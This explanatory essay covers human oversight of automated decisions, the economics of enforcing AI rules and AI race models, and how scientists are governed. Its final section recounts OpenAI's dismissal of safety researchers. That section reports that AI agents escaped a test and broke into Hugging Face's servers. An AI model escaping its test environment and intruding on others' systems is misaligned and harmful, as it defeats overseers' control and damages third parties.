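Suppose a benefits office uses software to decide claims, and a reviewer checks 200 of its decisions a day. The software errs in 2% of cases, so she sees four wrong decisions a day on average. If she catches a third of them, her review cuts the error rate from 2% to 1.33%. She still lets through an average of 2.67 errors a day, so over 250 working days about 667 people get a wrong decision that a human has approved.

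Catching a third is a reasonable assumption. In one experiment that *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes, 203 scientists reviewing a paper found about a third of its ten major errors. In another, 522 reviewers found an average of 2.6 out of nine. In an eight-hour day, the benefits reviewer has 2.4 minutes for each case.

The calculation also assumes that she never reverses a correct decision. If she reverses just 1% of the 196 correct ones, she adds 1.96 errors a day while removing 1.33, and the office would make fewer mistakes without her. She breaks even at about 0.7%. Green's evidence about bad overrides therefore matters, because when software is right 98% of the time, wrongly reversing even a small share of its correct decisions can cancel out the benefit of having a reviewer.

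Suppose claims increase, but the office hires nobody and still wants no more than 2.67 errors a day to get through. With *N* cases a day, the software makes 0.02*N* errors, so the reviewer must catch at least 1 − 133/*N* of them.

| Cases a day | Errors by the software | Share she must catch | Time for each case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 200 | 4 | 33% | 2 min 24 s |
| 400 | 8 | 67% | 1 min 12 s |
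| 800 | 16 | 83% | 36 s |
| 2,000 | 40 | 93% | 14 s |

She would have to catch almost every wrong decision while spending a tenth of the time on each case. Hiring nine more reviewers would restore the 2.4 minutes per case at 2,000 cases a day, but if each reviewer caught a third of the wrong decisions, about 27 a day would still go out.

Better software helps more. If its error rate fell to 0.2%, the ten reviewers would together let through 2.67 errors a day, provided they still caught a third. But they might catch a smaller share, because each would see a wrong decision only about once every two and a half days, and people tend to miss what they rarely see. In a 2005 experiment by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers searching mock baggage scans missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when one image in a hundred did.

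### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

Better interfaces have the most direct support. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training worked through six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained planted errors in three of the cases. One group also saw the model's accuracy on standard tests and a traffic light for each case. The light showed the average rating from three other AI models. That group scored 7.6 points higher. The margin of error runs from 1.4 to 13.9 points, so the benefit could be small, but the researchers assigned physicians at random, and the reviewers who scored them didn't know who had seen the lights.

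Explanations, a more popular remedy, have worked less well. Green cites experiments in which an explanation made people trust the machine more even when it was wrong. He is more hopeful about asking people to commit to an answer before they see the machine's, but the machine's answer can still mislead them. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumor cells in tissue images before seeing an AI's estimate. In 67 of 560 assessments, they then moved to the AI's side of an important threshold. They corrected a mistake in 29 of these and gave up a correct judgment in 38.

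Without time pressure, the same experts gave up correct judgments about as often as they did with it, though their errors were smaller. Shaw and Nave also found that wrong advice did harm with or without a time limit. The effort of disagreeing may matter more than time pressure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,784 people who were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra work. Some agencies require a written justification and a supervisor's approval for every override, which may prevent careless overrides but also makes agreeing easier than disagreeing.

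Overseers need the authority to refuse, but authority alone doesn't do much. The driver of the self-driving car that killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018 had full authority to brake, but the car alerted the driver only 0.2 seconds before the collision, according to The Parliament Magazine. Loyalty to an employer can also keep people from using their authority. In the Commission's interviews, professionals often put their company's interests ahead of fairness. *AI's human in the loop means you*, an opinion piece (McClune, 2026), argues that AI systems penalize the person who overrides them, since a model may react badly to a user's corrections and force the user to start over. None of the experiments described here tested whether protecting people who override AI systems would improve their decisions.

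An employer could also test its overseers by planting known errors at random among their cases, as suggested earlier for the insurer's appeal reviewers. Airports already do this with software that adds images of fake weapons to the X-rays of real bags and records whether the screener notices. If the benefits office added two wrong decisions a day to the reviewer's pile, it would have 500 tests after a year and would know her catch rate to within about four percentage points. It would also know the right answer in each case, which avoids one of the problems of proof that Laux and Ruschemeier describe. The office would have to remove the planted decisions before the letters went out, and it would learn only about the kinds of error it had thought to plant.

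Planted errors may also make overseers better, but this is less certain. The nearest evidence is Shaw and Nave's third experiment, which paid people for accuracy and told them immediately whether each answer was right. Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026) reports that these people were far more likely to reject wrong advice, although wrong advice still lowered their accuracy. An employer can give such prompt feedback on planted errors, but not on ordinary work, where nobody yet knows which decisions are wrong.

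AI can help the overseer, as it did with the traffic lights, and AI checkers can find many errors. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system found 71, the worst found 30, and all of them together found 93. The seven that every system missed were deletions, so a checker may be weakest at noticing what is missing. Litvak did not count false alarms, which matter to an overseer nearly as much as the errors found. If a checker flagged 71% of the benefits office's wrong decisions and 5% of its right ones, the reviewer would get about 13 cases a day, three of them real errors, and could spend more than half an hour on each. But 1.2 wrong decisions a day would go out without human review. The reviewer might also start trusting the flags as readily as others trust the original software. McClune mentions contractors hired to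 grade ChatGPT's answers who lost their jobs for having AI do the grading.

Green would move the main check to before an agency adopts an algorithm. The agency would have to justify the algorithm in writing, with evidence that the proposed human oversight works, and then win public approval. This would put the responsibility on the people who choose the system. The requirement would probably have stopped the Detroit police from buying software that was nearly always wrong. But it depends on someone having run a realistic trial with the actual staff and software, and few agencies have one to show.

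### Keeping the authority but losing the skill

These experiments tested people over a handful of cases or puzzles. Over years, people might keep the formal power to overrule a machine but lose the skill or the will to use it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the loss of skill in 1983, when she wrote that operators whose work is automated get out of practice and then have to step in when the machine fails. Ravindra describes the loss of will in *AI governance beyond compliance*. Staff keep approving decisions, but their confidence shifts to the software until disagreeing with it starts to feel irrational. Ravindra writes from experience of accessibility and public systems and offers no data.

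Some data suggest that using AI weakens people's own skills. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* of experienced doctors at four Polish centers who had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. In examinations done without AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the AI was introduced and in 22.4% a few months afterwards. But the study compared two periods without random assignment, so differences between the patients or a heavier workload could explain part of the fall. It also doesn't show whether the doctors would recover with practice. Wharton Executive Education warns that independent reasoning may weaken through disuse, but the experiments it describes did not follow anyone over time.

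The lost skill may not be worth keeping. Hardly anyone regrets that accountants no longer add up columns by hand. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which doctors with a language model scored 76% on written cases and doctors without one scored 74%, while the model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without one. Models have improved a great deal since. If a machine is that much better, requiring a doctor to have the last word could harm patients. However, written cases leave out the frightened patient who doesn't mention a symptom, and a hospital whose doctors can no longer read a scan cannot tell when an update makes its software worse.

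Skill is probably the easier of the two to preserve, because people can practice. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to have their pilots fly by hand more often, and a hospital could have its radiologists read some scans each month without AI. Practice won't help a reviewer who knows a decision is wrong but also knows that her manager counts overrides as delays. Ravindra suggests that organizations measure whether people can still contest a system's decisions, as they already measure its speed. The benefits office could begin with its planted errors. If the reviewer's catch rate falls year after year, testing her on the same cases without the software would help show which of the two she has lost. If she still gets them right, she probably has the skill and has stopped using it.

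## What makes a rule bind someone who would rather ignore it?

The benefits office could start planting errors among its reviewer's cases tomorrow, but nothing requires it to, and the results might embarrass whoever bought the software. Much of human-centered AI depends on people like that buyer doing extra work they would rather avoid. A rule changes their behavior only if ignoring it would leave them worse off than following it.

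### Four conditions

A rule binds a reluctant person or organization if four things are true:

1. The rule names who must act, unlike "AI must serve people."
2. Somebody else can observe whether they acted. An inspector can read a dated log, but can't see whether managers took safety seriously.
3. The sanction outweighs the gain from a breach. Lost customers or a prison term can count as well as a fine.
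4. An enforcer has the reach to impose the sanction and the will to do it.

A rule can meet three of these conditions and still fail. Police may know who stole a hospital's records but be unable to arrest him because he lives in a country that won't hand him over. The euro countries, by contrast, could have punished violations. They had agreed on limits on government deficits, published the figures and provided for fines, but after France and Germany exceeded the limits, the other finance ministers let them off in November 2003. The economist Scott Barrett, in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), cites this as a threat that turned out not to be credible.

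The conditions also assume that whoever the rule applies to can comply. Developers can't guarantee how a model will behave, so a rule that requires certain tests is easier for them to obey than a ban on deceptive models. Fines for deception would still give them a reason to try harder to prevent it.

### When a breach pays

The necessary size of a sanction depends on how likely it is. The economist Gary Becker, in *Crime and Punishment* (1974), an article that he first published in 1968, assumed that people commit an offense when they expect to gain more from it than from using their time in another way. For a company that cares only about its average profit, a breach pays when:

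gain > probability of a sanction × size of the sanction

Suppose a company with $20 billion in yearly revenue could gain $200 million by skipping a month of safety tests and launching before its rival. If the law caps the fine at $1 million, the company profits from skipping the tests even if it is certain to be fined. If the cap is 3% of revenue, or $600 million, the maximum fine deters the company only if the chance of being fined exceeds one third. Current AI laws include both kinds of cap.

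A one-third chance of collecting the fine is harder to reach than it sounds, because the regulator has to notice the breach, prove it and win the appeal. If its chances at those steps are 60%, 70% and 75%, the overall chance is 31.5%. The expected fine is then $189 million, which is $11 million less than the company gains from the breach.

The table shows how other losses change the result, assuming that a public finding of guilt would cost the company $300 million in lost sales and that the company can earn 10% a year on money it has not yet had to pay.

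| What a sanction costs the company | Amount | Chance of a sanction must exceed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $1 million fine | $1 million | No chance is high enough |
| $1 million fine and lost sales | $301 million | 66% |
| 3% fine, after five years of appeals | $373 million in today's money | 54% |
| 3% fine, paid at once | $600 million | 33% |
| 3% fine, and the company must hand over its gain | $800 million | 25% |
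| 3% fine and lost sales | $900 million | 22% |

In the second row, the threat to reputation is almost all that makes the rule bind. That threat can work without a regulator if a journalist finds out about the skipped tests, but customers have to hear about the breach and care about it. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), a mathematical model of companies that buy access to AI, gives one reason they might care. Unsafe models cost those companies money, so they will pay the provider more for safer ones. This gives the provider little reason to prevent harm to anyone else, such as a job applicant whom the customer's software wrongly rejects. In the same model, audits and fines raise spending on safety without costing the public money, but they also make AI less profitable and may slow its adoption.

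A government could try to save money on inspectors by making fines enormous. Becker showed that if offenders care only about the average result, a rare but severe punishment deters as well as a common mild one and costs less to administer. For the company in the example, though, a 1% chance of a sanction would call for a fine of $20 billion, its entire yearly revenue. Few courts would impose that, and a start-up or a lone hacker couldn't pay it. A $20 billion fine deters someone with little to lose no more than a $1 million fine does. So where the law caps fines or offenders are poor, enforcers have to make sanctions more likely, mostly by watching more closely.

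Personal liability makes the person who decides whether to break a rule weigh the penalty against her own gain. Suppose an executive would earn a $3 million bonus for launching on time, while shareholders would pay any fine. She may gain by skipping the tests even if the company loses on average. If a court could jail her or ban her from the industry, and she would give $30 million to avoid that, a 10% chance of it is enough to deter her. Becker values prison in money the same way, adding a prisoner's lost earnings to the value she places on her freedom, so prison costs high earners more. The company could reimburse her for a fine but couldn't serve her sentence. However, prosecutors would have to prove what she knew, so she might avoid being informed.

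Not everyone calculates like this, and Becker didn't claim that they do. His equation for the number of offenses includes people's willingness to break the law, which he thought education could reduce. But a rule that works only on conscientious people doesn't bind someone who would rather ignore it.

### The race model

So far the $200 million has been treated as a fixed sum. In practice, much of it would come from beating a rival, so the amount depends on what the rival does. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which came out of research on risks from future AI, presents the best-known model of this problem.

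Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, µ. Each team then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works. Otherwise the AI causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

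Suppose two teams both start at a safety level of 0.8, neither knows how capable either team is, and µ and *e* both equal 1. If one team lowers its level by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by one percentage point. Winning instead of losing is worth 0.8 to it, so it gains 0.008. However, it would have won half the time anyway, and those wins are now slightly more dangerous, so it loses 0.005. The gain is larger, so the team lowers its level, and the other team does the same. They stop at 0.5, where the gain and the loss are equal, and the chance of disaster is then 50%. If both had stayed at complete safety, each would still have won half the time and would have expected to do twice as well.

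With five teams, each wins only a fifth of the time, so a team that lowers its safety by 0.01 reduces its expected payoff by only 0.002. The teams keep cutting safety until it reaches 0.2, and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. For *n* teams, the safety level is µ/(*ne*), up to a maximum of 1. Halving the enmity between the original two teams therefore raises safety to 1 and removes the danger, because neither team then cares enough about winning to take a risk.

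In the model, teams that know more about their capabilities can face a higher risk of disaster. If capability matters more, with µ equal to 2, two hostile teams that know nothing about their capabilities choose complete safety. If each learns its own capability, the chance of disaster is one third, because a team that learns it is weak cuts precautions to compensate. If both learn both capabilities, the chance is five in twelve, or about 42%.

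Suppose the leader is 0.3 ahead and chooses a safety level of 0.5. The other team can win by choosing slightly less than 0.2, and it prefers a nearly 20% chance of success to losing. The leader has to drop to 0.3 before the other team gives up, because overtaking would then mean taking no precautions at all. A smaller lead would force the leader to drop even lower. However, Armstrong and colleagues found that when enmity is low, it can be safer for all teams to know each other's strength than for each to know only its own.

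This is compatible with the need to observe conduct, because the dangerous information in the model is about capability. A regulator could inspect a company's precautions without telling its rivals how close behind they are.

When companies are rivals, even a large risk of losing everything may not deter them from unsafe development. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a laboratory version of the AI race in which two companies choose each round between a safe step, which moves them forward by 1 and costs money, and an unsafe step, which moves them forward by 1.5. The leader at the end wins a prize, but unsafe steps raise a company's risk of losing everything it has earned. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) analyses a version in which each company must play either always safe or always unsafe. If an always-unsafe company loses everything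 less than 51.5% of the time, the only stable outcome is for both to play unsafe. Above 92.1%, both play safe. Between those thresholds, each company does best by copying the other.

A regulator that confiscated everything would have the same effect as that loss. If it caught 60% of offenders, it would deter a company whose rival obeyed the rules but not one whose rival ignored them. So a company that says it would comply if its competitors did may be telling the truth. The experiment's main finding, that falling behind drives players to take risks, also suggests regulators should watch the second-placed company at least as closely as the leader.

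### What critics dispute

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the best score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, include luck, since research often depends on it. In their model, a race in which all sides know each other's capabilities is more dangerous than one in which each side knows only its own, but only if small leads are very likely to decide the race. Otherwise, sharing this information is safer, because rivals often discover that they are too far apart for competition to be worthwhile. They quote Einstein, who said he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one.

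The original model also treats a disaster as no worse than losing to a bitter enemy. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) allows it to be much worse. In its model, two states can either pause or race toward superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost all economically useful work. The paper assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. For equally capable states in a winner-takes-all race where luck matters little, its formulas make racing the only stable outcome if a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. If a catastrophe is more than about 8.9 times as bad as a safe win is good, each state should pause whatever the other does.

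Between those figures, each state would pause if it trusted the other to pause too. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the real race is a trust dilemma of this kind. If they are right, a state may need reassurance about its rival more than it needs the threat of a sanction. The weak point is that leaders act on the harm they expect, so a president who thinks warnings of catastrophe are exaggerated will still race. Roussel and colleagues also treat each state as a single decision-maker, although presidents face elections and companies lobby them.

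Another disputed assumption is that a team can choose any safety level it likes. Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that racing makes technical safety problems harder to solve, because it leaves less time for them and draws researchers away. A team that decided late in the race to be careful might not know how to make its system safe.

Finally, the teams in the original model choose only once, while real companies watch each other for years. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms repeatedly choose how fast to go, and they are more likely to hold back if they care more about the future or if the danger is greater. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a finding by Fudenberg and Koh that hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain. This is nearly the opposite of the 2013 result, so the race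 model is a poor argument for secrecy. But most of these objections don't undermine the model's more basic point that rivals can cut precautions to a level none of them wants.

### How many people have to comply?

A few holdouts hardly matter for some goals, but a single one is enough to make others fail. In *Why cooperate?*, Barrett (2007) sorts the goals countries share by whose effort decides the result.

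Cutting greenhouse gases depends on everyone's total effort. A country that refuses to take part makes the result worse but doesn't cancel what the others have done. Eradicating smallpox depended on the weakest participant, because the disease could have spread again from the last country that had it. Barrett's chapter for the International Task Force on Global Public Goods puts the extra cost of eradication at about $100 million and the benefit at about $1.35 billion a year, but the campaign still nearly failed. Inventing a polio vaccine took only one strong participant. Researchers in the United States invented it, and the whole world uses it.

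The same actor can face all three kinds of goal. One group of scientists that finds a reliable way to detect deception in AI models can publish it for everyone. But if a thousand scientists know a dangerous method, any one of them can make it public by posting it online. Companies face a total-effort problem when they use hiring software, since each one that tests for bias protects its own applicants whatever its competitors do. They face a weakest-link problem when they could publish the weights of a model capable of designing a dangerous virus.

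Hackers nearly always present a weakest-link problem. Even if the threat of prison deters 99 groups from attacking a power grid, the hundredth can still break in. That is a reason to rely on defense as well as deterrence. A single software company can help everyone by fixing a flaw, provided that its customers install the fix.

Governments vary the most, because they can enforce some rules alone but not others. Any government can give its own citizens the right to appeal automated decisions to a human. But a government that tries to stop companies from training dangerous models may fail if those companies can move to a country with looser rules. That is why some developers and states offer to slow down only if others do.

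There is no world government to punish a state that refuses to cooperate, so other states have to do it. Barrett points out that the threat must be both severe and credible, but that severe threats tend to be less credible because harsh punishments usually hurt the countries that impose them. A government has a similar problem at home when it tries to punish a company it depends on for tax revenue and for its army's software.

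### Whom enforcement reaches

Governments are probably least willing to punish themselves. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) examines how American states distribute penalties for harm from AI. The Sanskrit words in the title come from the economist Amartya Sen, who used *niti* for rules and institutions and *nyaya* for what they deliver to people.

The researchers interviewed nine members of North Carolina's AI Leadership Council, five before and four after the state published its AI roadmap in July 2026. They also analyzed 49 policy documents from 19 states. Language models produced draft labels for passages in the documents. People checked those labels and judged for themselves which provisions were legally binding.

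One study of North Carolina's documents identified seven kinds of harm and compared the consequences for those responsible. Individual offenders face the most serious ones. Making AI-generated sexual images of an identifiable minor is a felony, and people can sue over realistic private images of them made with AI. One proposed law would let victims of other deepfakes sue their creators, and another would make developers report safety incidents within 72 hours, but neither bill has advanced since 2025. For state agencies that use AI, for instance to help decide who gets benefits, the documents mostly contain recommendations.

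The agencies' one relevant duty is to notify people whom their AI may affect, but the document that imposes this duty also rules out any right to enforce it. The document names who must act, and an outsider could check whether the notices went out, but a claimant who gets no notice can't use the document to demand one. Claimants keep their ordinary right to appeal a benefits decision, but they are unlikely to question the software's part in it if nobody has told them that software was used.

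Gaikwad and colleagues don't accuse officials of protecting themselves. A governor can order agencies to list their AI systems, but a right to sue needs the legislature. Council members also described overstretched staff, and one told the researchers, "The strategic roadmap has recommendations, the budget has mandates." The study covers one state in detail but uses only a single report for each of the other 18, so it can't show that the pattern is general. The researchers also didn't interview any residents.

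They recommend letting people enforce some of these duties themselves, by filing a complaint or a lawsuit. A claimant who has lost her benefits has a much stronger motive to hold the agency to its duties than the agency does.

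## Can scientists be bound?

Most rules for scientists come from other scientists or from whoever funds the work, because the people whom research will one day harm usually don't know about it and so can't complain, as a claimant who loses her benefits can. The table lists the main ways to constrain scientists, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Lever | Who applies it | Whom it reaches | The worst it can bring |
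| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Professional code | Societies such as the Association for Computing Machinery | Their members | Expulsion |
| Ethics review | Boards at universities and hospitals | Mostly researchers who study people | A refusal to let the study start |
| Publication rules | Conferences and journals | Anyone who wants to publish there | Rejection |
| Funding conditions | Government agencies, universities and foundations | Anyone who takes their money | Loss of the money |
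| Licensing and criminal law | Legislatures, regulators and courts | Everyone in the country | Loss of the right to practice, or prison |

### Does reading a code of ethics change anything?

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the largest professional society in computing, has had a code of ethics since 1972 and can expel members who break it. But nobody needs to belong to the ACM to write software, so an expelled programmer can keep working. A doctor who loses her license can't see patients.

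In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) gave 11 short dilemmas to 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers, who imagined they had just joined a company as lead developer. About half, chosen at random, read that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. The others read that it was based on the ACM code, and saw a short version of the code. For each dilemma, participants chose between two actions or answered that they were unsure.

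The code made no statistically significant difference to students' or professionals' answers on any of the 11 dilemmas. One dilemma resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which engineers programmed diesel cars to pollute less whenever they detected an emissions test. Among the professionals, 21 of the 49 who had seen the code would have written software to cheat a test, as would 21 of the 56 who hadn't seen it.

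The experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect. The comparison group had also read about strong ethical standards, so the result doesn't show that all talk of ethics is useless. Several earlier studies in other fields did find that people made fewer unethical choices when they had a code. Still, 40% of experienced developers said they would cheat the test. Knowing about the real scandal may help more. None of the 19 students who mentioned it afterwards would have written the software. They may have been more conscientious to begin with, but they may also have remembered what the scandal cost Volkswagen.

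### Review boards and conferences

Since 1974, American law has required a local institutional review board to approve federally funded research on human subjects. Congress acted after revelations about the Tuskegee study, in which government doctors left Black men with syphilis untreated. A board can stop a study, but only to protect the people taking part. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021) point out in *ESR* that under federal rules, boards should not weigh the long-range effects of applying what researchers learn. A team that builds a stress detector for offices would need approval to test it on volunteers, but the board wouldn't ask what employers might do with it.

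Much AI research involves no volunteers. In a chapter of Jamieson, Kearney and Mazza's *Realizing the Promise and Minimizing the Perils of AI for Science* (2025), the historians Marc Aidinoff and David Kaiser note that few people agreed to let developers train systems on their faces or medical records. Researchers who get such data from another company may never have to ask a board for approval.

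Conferences, where AI researchers publish much of their work, have tried to fill the gap. Reviewers for the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the field's main conferences, can flag a paper for ethical concerns. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte et al., 2026) found 2,498 flagged submissions, of which 1,857 were rejected or withdrawn. It also traced 446 that were resubmitted elsewhere or made public in a new version.

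In 217 of the 446, the authors had changed nothing related to the concern. In another 153, they had mainly changed the wording, for example by adding a discussion of harms. Only 76, or 17%, had changed their methods or procedures, for example by removing names from the data or adding safety tests. When the researchers read 25 review histories in full, they found that authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped those concessions after the rejection. One author told the researchers that reviews were "mostly to filter out papers".

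These figures probably make conference review look weaker than it is. They leave out authors who abandoned a project because of a flag and papers that ICLR accepted, whose authors had more reason to keep their promises. Some flags must also have been mistaken. But by the time reviewers see a paper, the team has usually collected its data and run its experiments. Nishi and colleagues recommend earlier review and want authors to disclose in confidence any old flags to the next conference. Neither change would affect a company that doesn't publish.

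### Rules with money behind them

Under Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review, an institute that funds AI research withheld each grant until the applicants had completed the review. Applicants had to describe the risks to society and say how their research design would reduce them, and at least two faculty members from different fields responded.

In its first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals, six large and 35 small. It asked for a further response on all six large proposals and ten small ones, and eventually supported all 41. Bernstein and colleagues, who designed the review, then surveyed the leaders of the small projects. Of the 23 who answered, 58% felt the review had influenced their design, and all were willing to go through it again. If it had influenced none of the 12 who didn't answer, the share among all 35 would be 38%.

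The survey had no comparison group or other measure of what the researchers would have done without a review, and a few had applied because they liked the idea of one. The changes also varied. A team building AI tutors committed to designing them for classrooms with a teacher present, which an outsider could check. A team working on the stress detector had named oppressive employers as a danger. The panel asked that team for specific protections but in the end accepted a discussion of data privacy and a promise to explain the privacy features in every paper, which would not stop an employer who bought the device from misusing it.

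Biologists have had much more experience of rules tied to research funding. In 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford and a few colleagues called for a voluntary halt to certain experiments with recombinant DNA, a new technique for joining genetic material from different organisms. They worried that someone might accidentally give a common bacterium resistance to antibiotics, or genes that cause cancer. In February 1975 a larger group, nearly all of them life scientists, met at Asilomar in California and proposed levels of containment to match the risk. The US government drew heavily on their proposals for its guidelines of June 1976, which bound researchers funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH).

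Asilomar is better evidence of a funder's power than of scientists' ability to govern themselves, although people often cite it as proof of the latter. A biologist at an American university could hardly run a laboratory without NIH funding. The NIH used this power in 1981, when it took grants away from Martin Cline, a Los Angeles physician who had tried gene therapy on two patients abroad without permission.

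Aidinoff and Kaiser stress that the public also helped make the rules. On the evening the government announced its guidelines, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, opened a hearing on whether Harvard and MIT should do the research there at all. A citizens' board met twice a week through the autumn, and in February 1977 the city passed its own ordinance. Unlike the federal guidelines, it required regular inspections and applied to everyone working within the city limits, whoever paid them. The research stayed, and Cambridge became one of the world's centers of biotechnology.

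AI has no equivalent of the NIH. According to Stanford's AI Index, companies produced nearly 90% of the notable AI models of 2024. The scientists training the most capable models don't apply for grants, so withholding grants can't bind them. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) that its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. That is $600,000 over 250 working days, far more than a typical academic grant pays in a year. Grant conditions would also have to improve. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) found that public funders in the United States, Britain and the European Union focus their criteria on benefits to society, which gives applicants little reason to mention harms.

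Bernstein and colleagues suggest that companies could require a similar review before giving their researchers other things they need, such as permission to hire. Requiring it for access to computing power would probably work better, since every frontier project needs that. But the company would be setting its own conditions and could waive them whenever a rival got ahead.

### He Jiankui and the criminal law

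In November 2018, He Jiankui, a researcher in Shenzhen, China, revealed that he had edited the genes of embryos that became twin girls. He had tried to make them resistant to HIV. Three years earlier, the organizers of an international summit had written that such work would be "irresponsible" until it was safe and had broad public support. The biologist David Baltimore, who had helped organize Asilomar, chaired the 2018 summit where He spoke. Baltimore told the audience that scientists had failed to regulate themselves.

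All the weaker controls had failed. He ignored the norm, and Chinese investigators later reported that he had raised his own money and that the ethics approval was forged. In December 2019 a court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan, then about $430,000. The charge was practicing medicine illegally, because China had no specific crime of making edited babies, though its legislature has since created one.

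In another chapter of the collection that Jamieson and colleagues edited, Baltimore and Robin Lovell-Badge write that they know of no further attempts, but they are reluctant to credit the summit statements for this. The prison sentence, the technical risks and the small number of parents who would need the procedure are all plausible explanations, and one case isn't enough to tell how much each mattered.

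The comparison with Asilomar suggests that norms work on people who need something from those who uphold them. Berg's colleagues needed NIH funding, but He Jiankui had found other money. Only the state could stop him, and it acted after the gene-edited girls were born.

Criminal law would be harder to use on AI researchers than on scientists who edit embryos. "Training an unsafe model" is not a distinct act like implanting an edited embryo, which leaves a patient and a child as evidence. The people who train a model may not know until months later what it can do, and they don't need a license to train it. Prosecutors have more success with narrower offenses. A US court sentenced James Liang, a Volkswagen engineer, to 40 months in prison for his part in the emissions fraud. Existing law protects employers from their scientists better than it protects the public. Another US court sentenced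 Anthony Levandowski, who had worked on Google's self-driving cars, to 18 months for stealing his employer's trade secrets, though President Trump pardoned him.

Strict laws also have drawbacks. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard asked colleagues to stop publishing research on nuclear fission, but a team in Paris published anyway. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the government a monopoly on the necessary materials and made whole categories of research secret by default. The Soviet Union had a bomb three years later. Aidinoff and Kaiser write that officials meanwhile used the secrecy rules to silence scientists who criticized nuclear policy.

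### Scientists as enforcers

Scientists can also enforce rules on their employers. They can refuse to do the work, as in 2018, when thousands of Google employees protested against a contract to analyze drone footage for the Pentagon. Google let the contract lapse, but the Pentagon found other suppliers. Scientists can also report breaches, which may help more because regulators often have no other way to learn of them. Volkswagen's engineers raised objections with their managers but, according to McNamara and colleagues, did not go to the authorities.

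California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is meant to make such reports safer at frontier developers. It covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the state attorney general, to federal authorities, or to someone inside the company who has authority over them or can investigate. To be protected, they need reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act or poses a specific and substantial danger through a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is roughly a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from one incident. The company may not retaliate against these employees or use a contract to silence them. If an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. Large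 developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports.

SB 53 doesn't protect contractors or an engineer on another team who comes across a danger. California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a suspected crime or violation, but a reckless experiment may not break any law. SB 53 also doesn't protect someone who goes to a journalist or an outside researcher.

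European law is broader in some respects. Since August 2026, the EU's Whistleblower Directive has covered breaches of the AI Act. It protects contractors, former staff and job applicants as well as employees, and allows them to go public if the authorities fail to act or the danger is imminent. In the United States, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in 2025, would protect AI staff nationwide who report dangers to federal agencies or Congress. Anyone fired for such a report could get the job back, with double back pay.

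OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in the autumn of 2026 shows how hard it can be to tell a whistleblower from a leaker. In July, OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. It brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, to investigate. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

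On 9 October, OpenAI said a thorough investigation had found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). The company denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) reported that OpenAI suspected them of leaking model designs to an outside expert. According to Constantin's *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (2026), the company had reportedly checked their personal phones. It found disappearing messages switched on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research.

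The researchers deny sharing any confidential information outside the company. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored, and the three wrote that he had removed sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. They also fear that how the company has talked about the dismissals will discourage others from disagreeing openly.

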